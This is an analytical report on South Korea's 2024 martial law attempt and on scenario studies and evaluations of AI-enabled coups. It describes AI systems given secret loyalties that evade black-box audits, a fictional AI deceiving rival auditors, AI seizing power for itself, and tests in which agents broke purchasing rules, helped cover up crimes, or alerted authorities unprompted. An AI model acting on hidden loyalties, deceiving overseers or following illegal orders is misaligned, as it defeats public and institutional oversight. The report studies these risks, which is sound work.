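The five senior commanders could not use ignorance as a defense. Yeo got the longest sentence, 18 years, partly because he knew from his meetings with Yoon and Kim that the plan was illegal, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kwak had taken the leading part in sending special forces to stop the vote, but he confessed early and testified consistently against Yoon, and he got nine years. Witnesses like Kwak are part of the reason the record is so full, but they cooperated after the attempt had failed.

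Soldiers began leaving the Assembly soon after the vote, well before Yoon gave way. The vote gave every commander a lawful reason to stop. Broadcasters carried it live, so each commander could assume the others had seen it too. Guatemala's officers changed sides in 1993 after a similar signal from the Constitutional Court.

### Newsrooms that kept their power and water

The decree put all media under military control. The plotters planned to shut down critical outlets but did not occupy a broadcaster. Prosecutors say Yoon gave the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, written instructions to cut off power and water at midnight to outlets including the newspapers *Hankyoreh* and *Kyunghyang Shinmun* and the broadcaster MBC. Lee phoned the police chief and the head of the national fire agency.

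The fire chief, Heo Seok-gon, told lawmakers in January 2025 that Lee had named several media outlets and asked him to cooperate if the police wanted help cutting off the outlets' power and water. Heo said he took no action because this was not the fire service's job. The message also reached Seoul's fire chief, but no crew went out. Lee denies passing on any such order. A court convicted him in February 2026.

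Nobody in this chain is known to have refused openly. Heo was waiting for a request from the police, who were busy at the Assembly and never made one. The newsrooms stayed on air and broadcast the Assembly's vote to demand an end to martial law. That vote came within about an hour and a half of the call and left the order with little purpose. Heo's inaction might have mattered more if the vote had come later.

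### The note to the finance minister

Finance usually becomes urgent later, but someone had already planned for it. At the cabinet meeting before the declaration, the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, received a folded sheet of paper telling him to secure enough reserve funds, stop all money going to the National Assembly, including salaries, and draw up a budget for an "emergency legislative body".

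It matters who wrote the note because a budget for another legislature suggests a plan to replace the Assembly rather than to warn it. Choi said that Yoon had told him to look at the paper and that someone else handed it to him. Yoon told the Constitutional Court that he had not given Choi any note. Kim Yong-hyun testified that he had written it and that the new body was meant to handle emergency economic measures, not to replace the Assembly. Kim had an interest in protecting Yoon, but Choi also had a reason to distance himself from the note.

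By his own account, Choi gave the sheet to an aide and went to meet the central bank governor and the financial regulators about calming the markets. After the Assembly voted, he and the aide agreed to ignore the sheet. Choi says he had objected to martial law before the declaration. But his hesitation is the least informative of the night, because he did not have to choose between paying and refusing until it was fairly clear that Yoon had lost.

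### The cabinet and the election commission

South Korean law requires the cabinet to discuss martial law before a president declares it, with at least 11 members present. Yoon first called only a few ministers. According to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026), prosecutors argued that he added more at Prime Minister Han Duck-soo's suggestion, to reach a quorum and make the declaration look legitimate. Yoon testified that he had planned a meeting all along, and the Supreme Court found too little evidence that he was lying.

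Han says he proposed the meeting in the hope that other ministers would talk Yoon out of martial law. An appeals court sentenced him to 15 years for helping to legitimise the decree. In November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had not sufficiently proved the case, according to ABC News' *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-PM* (2026). EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Supreme Court Sends Han’s Martial Law Case Back* (2026) says they had not sufficiently proved his intent when he suggested the meeting. The courts have spent more than a year on whether he was helping a self-coup or trying to stop it.

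Several ministers objected at the cabinet meeting, but it lasted about five minutes and they had no vote that could bind Yoon. Ministers had to be present but had no power to refuse, so the meeting doesn't count as a check that made their cooperation necessary, although it left about 11 witnesses. Ryu Hyuk, a justice ministry official, resigned that night rather than attend a meeting about martial law, but his resignation didn't affect what happened at the Assembly.

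The plotters met least resistance at the election commission, where they hoped to find evidence of fraud. Military intelligence soldiers entered its headquarters within minutes of the declaration, took the phones of the few staff on duty and photographed servers. Their commander, Moon Sang-ho, had planned to arrest and question employees. According to 최, the September judgment held that he must have known this was illegal, because his command has no power to investigate civilians in peacetime.

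Yeo had separately sent counterintelligence teams to take or copy the servers. His command's lawyers objected, and the officer in charge told the teams to keep their distance from the buildings. Some waited at roadside shops until it was over.

### Refusal or bad planning?

There is a good case that Yoon caused his own failure. He and Kim expected martial law to last, and according to the February judgment the Assembly's quick vote upset the plan. The police chief had only hours to prepare. The airspace officer delayed the helicopters because nobody had told him their purpose, so the delay was as much a planning failure as a refusal. Yoon told troops not to carry live ammunition, Lee told his men to go unarmed, and Park forbade tasers and blank rounds, so the night is a poor test of whether South Korean soldiers would have fired on a crowd.

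Other rulings make the attempt look less hasty. The September court found that Yeo had prepared over a long period, because his notes listed the 14 arrests, the detention sites and the election servers, and much of what followed matched them. Lee had written a note about sealing off the Assembly the day before. On 4 December 2026, an appeals court found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to create conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Prosecutors date those flights to October 2024, about two months before the declaration. These findings are compatible with February's if Yoon had wanted martial law for some time but the preparations were crude and he decided late to seize the Assembly.

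The September judges found that so little violence occurred because field commanders and soldiers were passive and citizens resisted. They refused to give Lee full credit for it. The Constitutional Court had explained the Assembly's quick vote in much the same way.

Bad planning probably explains why the soldiers arrived late, and reluctance helps to explain why they achieved so little in the time they had. Better preparation might have spared them the argument over airspace, but Colonel Cho understood his order, and so did Hong, if his testimony is accurate. The two problems were also connected, because Kim hid the plan expecting people to resist, and the secrecy caused some of the confusion. A plotter who did not fear refusal could have briefed everyone properly.

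### Would software have hesitated?

No court has considered this question, and the answers in the right-hand column are inferences from why each person held back.

| Who hesitated | Apparent reason | Would software given the same order have done so? |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace officer | Nobody stated a purpose | Probably, if clearance required one, until headquarters overrode it |
| Police at the gates | Doubts about keeping lawmakers out | Only with a rule that protected lawmakers' access |
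| Head of the Assembly's guards | Unclear, perhaps sympathy or caution | Probably not, since he let people in against his orders |
| Colonel Cho | Did not think soldiers should remove lawmakers | Only if its designers had ruled out such orders |
| Soldiers facing the crowd | Unwillingness to hurt civilians | Not from reluctance, though limits on force might have stopped it |
| Deputy intelligence director | Alarm at the names on the list | Probably not, unless tracing people required a warrant |
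| Counterintelligence teams | Their own lawyers' objections | Only if legal approval was a condition of acting |
| Fire chief | Not his service's job | Probably not, if software controlled the supply and the order carried valid authority |
| Finance minister | Perhaps waiting to see who would win | Probably not, since payment systems usually accept or reject an instruction at once |

If these guesses are right, ordinary software would reliably have reproduced only the airspace officer's delay, and he gave way when his superiors insisted. Most senior officers and police chiefs obeyed, and a more capable AI system could have done better by firmly refusing, from the first order, to help block a legislature. But the defence ministry, which Kim headed, would choose the rules for its own systems.

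Even an AI system with good rules could help carry out a plan hidden from it, because a flight clearance, a request to locate 14 phones and an instruction about the water supply can each look legitimate alone. The people who received these orders could turn on a television and learn what they were part of. The AI system would need the same access to outside information to connect its task to an attack on the Assembly, and it would need permission to act on what it learned.

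Software would also have made half-hearted obedience harder to hide. The counterintelligence teams could stay near their targets without entering, and the guards' chief could let a few lawmakers past while appearing to enforce the closure. Few of them had to defy Yoon openly, which probably made holding back easier. If machines had reported their positions and actions to headquarters, Kim could have seen almost immediately which orders were not being carried out.

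## Scenario studies of coups that use AI instead of people

South Korea's defence minister hid much of the martial law plan because he expected people to resist it. In an April 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what coup plotters could do if they no longer needed most of the people who might resist. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

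### Three ways to need fewer people

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or a small group above the law or the institution. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so the robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order. This can happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the army buys the robots.

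Singular loyalties remove the subordinates who might refuse orders, but a court or parliament can still see whom the machines obey and object. If the loyalty is secret, they lose that chance. Forethought worries most about company executives creating secret loyalties. It describes an AI system that replaces senior engineers and follows any legal instruction, because managers rejected stricter ethical limits as bad for productivity. If an executive tells the system to build a secret loyalty into its successor, it complies, because the instruction may be unethical but is legal. Each generation could then pass the loyalty to the next until it reached the army's machines. In 2025 Forethought judged that this would be very difficult to do unnoticed because it required so much technical work, but automated AI research would remove the engineers who now do that work and might report it.

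A usurper with exclusive access to powerful AI would no longer have to recruit strategists, lawyers or weapons designers, and opponents would not have equally good advice. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI company might control the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. About 20 million people now work in research and development worldwide, so the low estimate is a quarter of that workforce and the high estimate is 2,500 times its size. The advantage could be overwhelming, but it is hard to judge from such a wide range whether it would be.

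### Five paths and the people they replace

Forethought describes four ways to use AI to gain control of armed force, and a fifth path in which AI assists an ordinary coup or backsliding. The last column of the table is an inference from the scenarios.

| Path | Historical function | People the usurper no longer needs | People who might still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command of military AI | Armed units | Soldiers and junior officers | Officials, legislators and judges who approve the command rules |
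| Secret loyalties in military AI | Armed units | The whole chain of command | Engineers and auditors who can examine the training |
| Hacking of military AI | Armed units | Commanders of the hacked units | Security staff, and commanders whose units use different software |
| Hidden build-up of a new force | Armed units | Soldiers, weapons designers and factory workers | Suppliers and inspectors |
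| AI-assisted coup or backsliding | Broadcasting, administration and finance | Advisers and many officials | Officers, legislators, judges and voters |

The first three paths require an army that has already deployed many autonomous weapons, but it need not be fully automated. Forethought cites De Bruin's examples of 60 soldiers who overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson says a usurper could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Inaction helped the plotters in the same way in the earlier ten-unit example, where machines shut down whenever command was in dispute.

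In a hidden build-up, plotters would raise their own force instead of using the army's machines. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so somebody would almost certainly notice. Forethought argues that a company with automated factories and general-purpose robots might be able to convert them to military use quickly, without workers who could raise the alarm.

In the report's scenario of a conventional military coup, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters gain control of it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has the army's support and has effectively succeeded. Singh's theory suggests that this message could have the effect of a national broadcast, but only if officers know that all their colleagues consult the same adviser. Otherwise, each officer would have no way to tell what the others believe, like a German district commander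 reading a telex in July 1944.

AI could change where a government's money comes from as well as who processes its payments. Forethought compares AI revenue to oil revenue because a government that can live on taxes from a few AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. The State Bank's staff in Petrograd could delay the Bolsheviks because the money was in their vaults, but a ruler with a new source of revenue might not need such people.

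### Control points inside an AI company

In these scenarios, the people who run an AI company, the process that trains its models and access to the strongest models can each matter more than a palace or a television station. None of the historical usurpers had to control a technology company.

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner 2025), published by AI Futures Project, is a scenario set mainly in 2027 and 2028. The head of the leading AI company fears that the government will take control of it. He has private access to a model that never refuses a request, and he uses it to make the company's other models secretly loyal to him. The government later sets up a committee to oversee the company, but the AI it supervises is already loyal to him. An ally wins the presidency in 2028, and the executive becomes the real ruler without declaring a coup.

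The decisive act takes place in August 2027, more than a year before that election. Neither the Cline Center nor Powell and Thyne would have anything to record at that point, because nobody has openly challenged the government. A rule requiring people to approve orders to soldiers or payments from the treasury would apply too late to stop him from corrupting the models, though it might limit what he could do with them.

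The executive does need a few employees to give him access he lacks, so he tells them he is investigating threats from insiders. They are unwitting accomplices, much like the South Korean officers who knew only part of the plan. Kastner suggests that a company with better security would have required several people to authorise that access, even for its chief executive.

Montesinos's control of army promotions is probably the nearest historical parallel to controlling how an AI model is trained. It took him years to fill the top posts with his own appointees, and any of them could still have turned against him. Training can shape every copy of a model at once. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it "plays a crucial role" in training Anthropic's models, so the people who write such a document have a kind of power that no army recruiter has had. Outsiders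 may struggle to check how they use it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that when models were deliberately given a hidden loyalty, auditors who could only question the models mostly missed it, while checks of the training data reliably found the planted examples.

*AI Integrity* (2026) also discusses the risk that executives might instil secret loyalties in AI systems, but its precedents are Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Corporate fraud is probably a better guide than coups to whether insiders can deceive auditors, but it is less useful for predicting what happens next because none of those executives was trying to take over a state.

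### How much a scenario can prove

Kastner's colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI does not itself take over. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30%, the overall chance of such a dictatorship would be 1.4% to 14%. These are openly guesses. Powell and Thyne counted hundreds of attempted coups, but there are no AI-enabled coups to count, so a scenario can't establish how often they would happen.

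A scenario can show how a coup that uses AI instead of people might happen. If each step follows from the last and the assumptions are reasonable, readers learn that existing safeguards leave a route open. But a detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. If it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance of happening. Dismissing every scenario for this reason would still be a mistake, because there may be several routes to a coup. Five independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a 23% chance that at least one succeeds.

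The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels-based think tank, says it chose the scenarios in *Advanced AI possible futures* partly to provoke thought, and recommends using them to test policies. Kastner's story is useful for this too, however likely or unlikely it is. A reader can ask whether a proposed safeguard would have stopped the executive in August 2027 or only inconvenienced him a year later.

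### Does the history of coups still apply?

The strikers in Berlin, the pilots in Algiers and Colonel Cho in Seoul all show that plotters needed people's cooperation, but there is a serious case that AI could remove that need. Davidson tells AXRP that mature democracies have been quite robust against military coups, and that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too. Their attitude protects a country only while its army consists of such soldiers. Davidson also mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians after much of society stopped cooperating. Sufficiently capable AI might have let that government replace the people who refused.

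However, the scenarios rely heavily on older ideas about coups. Davidson explains in the same interview that a minority of the army can win if everyone else thinks it has already won, which is Singh's theory. All the routes through military AI end with armed units that either act or stand aside. Even Kastner's executive has to shape what people believe and gain influence over the administration.

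He also needs many people to make the wrong decision. The president shuts down rival AI projects and gives their computing power to his company. Officials dismiss the rivals' suspicions as envy. The army adopts his AI reluctantly, and voters elect his ally. People remain necessary at each step, but they don't stop him because the AI that advises them is working for him. Requiring human involvement would do little good here unless those people had a source of information that he did not control.

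History therefore seems a good guide to the work a usurper needs done, but a poor guide to who will do it and when they will last be able to refuse. A fully automated army would not inherently require human officers, so people will remain necessary only if someone keeps them necessary.

Backsliding may change less quickly, because it often depends on elections. Davidson called Hungary perhaps the best recent example, and eight months later Hungarian voters removed Orbán. AI could help a leader win votes or weaken an election commission, but as long as the count is honest, millions of people can still vote against the leader.

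### Would AI obey a usurper?

Developers can train AI to refuse, as Anthropic tries to do with the rules in Claude's constitution. Tests of public models suggest that such rules have some effect, but an uneven one.

Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, including requests to build surveillance systems and to spread disinformation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted every direct request, while xAI's Grok complied with half of them and DeepSeek's model with nearly 80%. All five almost always complied when asked to make a routine change to software, even though the software's files made its authoritarian purpose clear. The models failed to connect a small task to the project it served, and the same failure would have been a problem with many of the orders given in Seoul.

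Anthropic has since used the test in training. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than earlier versions. That is encouraging, but a score on a test used in training is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a new situation. The newsletter calls for new scenarios that developers can't see in advance.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that also covers more ordinary struggles for power. It tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others, in settings from workplaces to governments. The models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. The rate was 13.8% when the loser would be one person and 41.3% when it would be a whole society. The difference suggests that the number of people who stand to lose has some effect on whether models refuse.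 Refusing isn't always right, since some attempts to take power, such as seeking a rival's job, are legal.

The differences between models matter more to a usurper. Models' average refusal rates for all power-related requests ranged from 1% to 35%. If a plot needs AI to complete 20 tasks and a single refusal would stop it, a 41.3% chance of refusal on each task leaves about a 1 in 42,000 chance of completing all 20. With a model that refuses 1% of the time, the chance is 82%. A strict model therefore offers little protection if the usurper can choose a lenient one.

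Martorell and colleagues also found that models refused more often when the request came from another AI agent instead of a person. That could slow a usurper whose orders pass through several layers of software. But the tests used single messages and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so an AI system working on a long task might behave differently. And as Hall acknowledges, tests of public models can't show what insiders with special access could make a model do. The executive in Kastner's story uses a model that has no safeguards.

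An AI could also disobey in a more dangerous way, by taking power for itself. The AI Futures Project scenario assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want but can't reliably check which goals it has. The article admits that these assumptions are in tension. Without a reliable check, an executive can't tell whether the AI is loyal or is serving him only until it can seize power. Kastner hopes this uncertainty will deter some would-be dictators. But an AI that betrays a usurper would not necessarily return power to the lawful government.

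Even a well-intentioned rule can be hard to apply. Forethought points out that a leader might offer AI a legal argument that human soldiers would not take seriously. Training AI to judge legality for itself would reduce this danger, but officers and elected officials may be reluctant to trust machines with such decisions. Hall notes that some people also object to private companies deciding which government requests are acceptable.

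### Rival companies and physical work

If several companies had equally good AI, each could check the others' systems and warn the public. Forethought accepts that a single dominant project would make a coup much more likely, and Kastner gives the fictional company a large lead for the same reason. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a small lead could grow even if every company followed the same path, as long as growth kept speeding up.

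Suppose, for example, that one company is always six months behind another. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. Now suppose instead that capability is inversely proportional to the time a company has left before some future date, so capability doubles each time the remaining time halves.

| Leader's months remaining | Rival's months remaining | Leader's advantage |
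|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 1.25 times |
| 6 | 12 | 2 times |
| 1 | 7 | 7 times |

No real technology could follow this curve to its end, because capability would become infinite. But the example shows that a six-month gap may be harmless early on and decisive later. Rivals' ability to restore the balance therefore depends on whether growth levels off before the gap becomes too large and whether they act in time.

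Rivals also need officials to take their doubts seriously. In Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, rivals are allowed to audit the leading company's AI, but it deceives their weaker systems, and officials ignore the rivals' remaining doubts. One reader of the LessWrong version thought the losing side would notice such a large shift in power. Kastner replied that the AI in the story was superhuman at politics. That makes the story consistent but leaves open whether any AI could fool so many suspicious people for so long.

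Physical work might give them more time. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it says robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. In Kastner's story, AI does most of the company's software research by July 2027, but robot factories don't spread until late 2028.

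If automation happened in that order, clerks, analysts and bank officials would lose the power to obstruct a usurper by refusing to work before soldiers, train drivers and repair crews did. In the meantime, a usurper could run ministries with software but would still need people to guard buildings and keep the electricity on. In 1920, such software might have let Kapp issue decrees without Brecht's stamps, but it could not have replaced the workers who left Berlin without electricity or water.

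## What AI systems now do in armies, media, administration and finance

In December 2026 AI had taken over parts of the work of armies and ministries, but none could run without people in the way some of the scenarios imagine. The important change for a usurper is substitution, in which AI replaces people whose refusal could have stopped an order. A system that drafts a letter only assists the official, who can still refuse to sign it. But assistance can also reduce the number of people who could refuse. If software lets two analysts do the work of 20, and each is 90% likely to go along with an illegal order, the chance that nobody objects rises from 12% to 81%.

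### Armies: choosing targets, flying drones and holding ground

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei told reporters that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web.

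If a system produces a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, and each review takes a hypothetical ten minutes, seven people working around the clock could approve them all. If each review took an hour, it would take 42 people. A rule that a person must approve each strike can therefore leave very few people able to refuse, unless it also sets how many people must take part and how long they have.

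Reviewers also need to know what they are approving. A person made the final decision on a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Most armed drones still have pilots, who can refuse to fire much as soldiers can, though they are farther from the people they would kill. In a few conflicts, armies have used drones that strike independently, but they have not deployed them widely, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). These activists want a ban, so they have little reason to understate how common the weapons are.

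Holding a building is harder to automate than hitting it from the air. The soldiers at South Korea's National Assembly had orders to keep some people out and carry others away, and their commanders did not want a massacre. A drone can't check passes or lift a legislator who sits down. Ground robots have made some progress in war. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots without any Ukrainian infantry present. But those Russians faced death if they stayed, while a crowd of unarmed citizens may refuse to move because they doubt the machines will be used to kill them. A usurper willing to kill the crowd could manage with much less capable machines.

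The Pentagon plans to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The two officials running the project report directly to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

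The plan is to build cheap drones faster and use them in war, and nothing in it concerns their use at home. But it is a move away from counterbalancing. Luttwak's warning about South Korea, where a merged security service helped Chun Doo Hwan take power, is relevant here, and more so if the new command will control drones in action than if it will mainly buy them and train the people who use them.

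Congress can influence that choice, because a new combatant command needs legislation. The officials plan to consult Congress by the end of December on the powers they want. If Congress passes no law, they say, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Under the memo, the armed services must also create career fields for robotics, so the Pentagon evidently expects to need more specialists. Luttwak observed of transport planes that a few technicians can sometimes stop a force that thousands of ordinary soldiers could not.

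At UN talks in Geneva on 21 November, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control, but ABC News reports that the proposal fell short. The talks are held under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision.

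Even a binding agreement might not apply to a coup. The convention covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless the new rules have a wider scope, they could restrict the use of a drone over a battlefield but not over a crowd outside parliament.

### Media: AI writes, people get it believed

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, describes what the operators did with AI and what came of it.

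Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Local recruits, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, wrote much of what the organisation published (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their own superiors, but also for some forged documents and audio scripts.

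Their most successful trick relied at every stage on people who did not know they were helping. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

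OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, from Category One, for posts that stay within one community, to Category Six, for campaigns that provoke a policy response or calls for violence. It rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first operation it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

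Two campaigns that relied more on AI-written posts did worse. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank*, typical posts got few views, and OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three. A Chinese effort to turn Americans against data centres reached only Category One, SlashGear reports in *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*.

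Three campaigns are too few to show that AI-written posts don't work, and OpenAI is rating misuse of its own product. It also relies partly on what the operators told their bosses, and the Russians sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with. But the Iranian campaign shows the same pattern within a single operation. Its AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention, while it placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The articles appeared over about 15 months, at a rate of six or seven a month. A small team with good enough English could have written that many by hand.

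Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write text that legitimate outlets would publish. With AI, the operators no longer needed a fluent writer, who might have refused the work, but they still needed editors to accept the articles.

Unlike a propaganda campaign, a coup announcement has to convince officers within a few hours, and OpenAI's findings contain no evidence that fluent text would do that. AI-generated text and video might be more useful later, when a new regime has to fill airtime after its journalists have walked out.

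A commercial AI service also adds a company that can refuse to help. If the Russian operators had written their reports by hand, OpenAI would have had nothing to read and no accounts to ban. A government that runs a model on its own computers avoids that risk, and can also decide what the model will not discuss. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes an experiment to detect such censorship by asking models political questions in English, and also in Chinese if the models were developed in China. The experiment checks whether models refuse outright or deflect, and whether rewording a question changes the answer. It also distinguishes criticism that could help people organise from criticism that could not, which matters because opponents of a coup have to coordinate too.

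### Administration: records, case decisions and policing

In the Berlin, Petrograd and Algiers cases, officials resisted by withholding stamps, keys and files. The Pentagon is now testing AI to help classify and handle military records, including some of its most sensitive files (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In a memo, the Pentagon blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission.

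Faster classification could benefit everyone, since too much secrecy also hides wrongdoing. But the label on a record determines who may read it. In Peru a bookkeeper could expose Montesinos because she had access to his tapes. If software sets the labels and gives an illegal order a high enough one, the clerk who might have leaked it may never see it. The danger is smaller if people, preferably outside the office that issued the order, can still review and overturn the labels. A pilot shows only what the Pentagon intends to try, so it isn't evidence that AI has replaced any records staff.

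Governments automated decisions about individuals before today's AI. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with averages from tax records and demanded repayment of supposed debts. Officials had previously checked such mismatches by hand. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging would need a change in the law, but the scheme went ahead and raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people. It didn't need an official to review each case, so it didn't depend on people who might have noticed an absurd debt and refused to send the letter.

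The software was simple, which suggests that legal authority has limited the automation of case decisions at least as much as technology has. European data protection law, for instance, requires some human involvement by giving people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal effects. One of its exceptions lets a country's own law authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards. A leader with a compliant legislature could use that exception widely.

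Police use AI mainly to search and to write. In London, live facial recognition compares faces in the street with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone it flags. Since 2024 the American company Axon has sold software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio for officers to check and sign. Neither system makes arrests, but the arrest teams in Seoul also had difficulty finding people. With access to enough cameras and phone records, software could have located their targets, leaving the arrests to people.

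Job cuts are poor evidence that AI has taken over officials' work, because a ministry may cut staff to save money and leave their work undone. It would be more useful to know how many decisions take effect without human approval, and whether a trained official could still make them if the system went down.

### Finance: payments run themselves, but permission does not

Treasuries and central banks automated routine payments long before chatbots. Interbank systems settle transfers without anyone checking each one, and governments pay most salaries and pensions from prepared files. A strike like the one by accountants in Petrograd would therefore take longer to stop regular payments today. AI has mostly been used to look for suspicious payments. The US Treasury said in October 2024 that machine learning had helped it identify $1 billion in cheque fraud in the previous financial year.

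Under US federal law, a named official must still certify payments before the Treasury makes them. This certifying officer vouches that each payment is legal and correct, and may personally have to repay the money if it is not. The requirement gives somebody a chance to refuse, but an officer may certify thousands of payments in one file, so it doesn't ensure that anyone examines each one.

Whoever controls access to a payment system can matter as much as whoever approves the payments. The Washington Post reported that David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, left in January 2025 after a dispute with allies of Elon Musk over access to the federal payment system. This was a dispute within an elected government, not a coup, and opponents challenged the access in court. But it showed how quickly an official who objects can be gone from his post, as Shipov was at Russia's State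 Bank.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gives some idea of what could happen if AI took over the approvals. It tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a company, with rules to follow. Financial incentives, managers' demands, pressure from employees and news that others had broken rules without being punished each led to many violations. The models' benchmark scores didn't predict which would keep following the rules, and writing the rule into a model's instructions was not enough by itself to prevent violations.

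Their oddest finding was that stating the penalty for a violation could make a model more likely to break the rule, because it began to weigh the fine against the benefit. Personal liability is meant to make human certifying officers more careful, and prison sentences for Fujimori's ministers may have helped persuade Castillo's to resign. Such deterrents might not work on software, which has no savings to lose and can't go to prison. A company's purchasing desk is also a much easier setting for this test than a central bank on the night of a coup, where the person applying the pressure might have soldiers in the building.

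### How models respond to unlawful orders

Models refuse most reliably when an order is openly criminal. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for breaches of the law of war, such as advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused over 90% of the prompts and the best refused more than 98%, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). That paper warns that such refusals may not last when a model works independently or over a long conversation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) says its test is one of the only published tests of language models against the law of war. It follows models through a series of decisions in simulated conflicts, because many real choices are neither clearly legal nor clearly criminal.

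The models Mavi and colleagues tested are now old, and many orders in a coup, like the request for a flight clearance in Seoul, are much less obviously illegal than the orders in their test.

Results are worse when the order comes from a boss and the model can act on it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) gave AI agents instructions from a chief executive to help cover up crimes, and ran the scenario ten times with each model.

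| Model | Runs in which it followed the illegal instructions |
|---|---|
| Amazon's Nova 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Z.ai's GLM 4.7 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 of 10 |
| xAI's Grok-4 | 5 of 10 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 |

Besides refusing, Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. An AI system that did this in a ministry could act as a check, as Montesinos's bookkeeper did, but false alarms could lead officials to ignore its warnings. Ten runs is also a small sample, since a model that refused only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all ten.

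Hall's experiment and one by Martorell and colleagues asked models to help somebody gain power, which the previous two experiments did not. Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests of three kinds. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power without anyone else losing it, 14.5% of those in which someone else would lose power without the user gaining it, and 23.6% of those in which the user would gain what someone else lost. The last figure is six percentage points higher than the first two combined, so the models seem to react to the taking of power itself.

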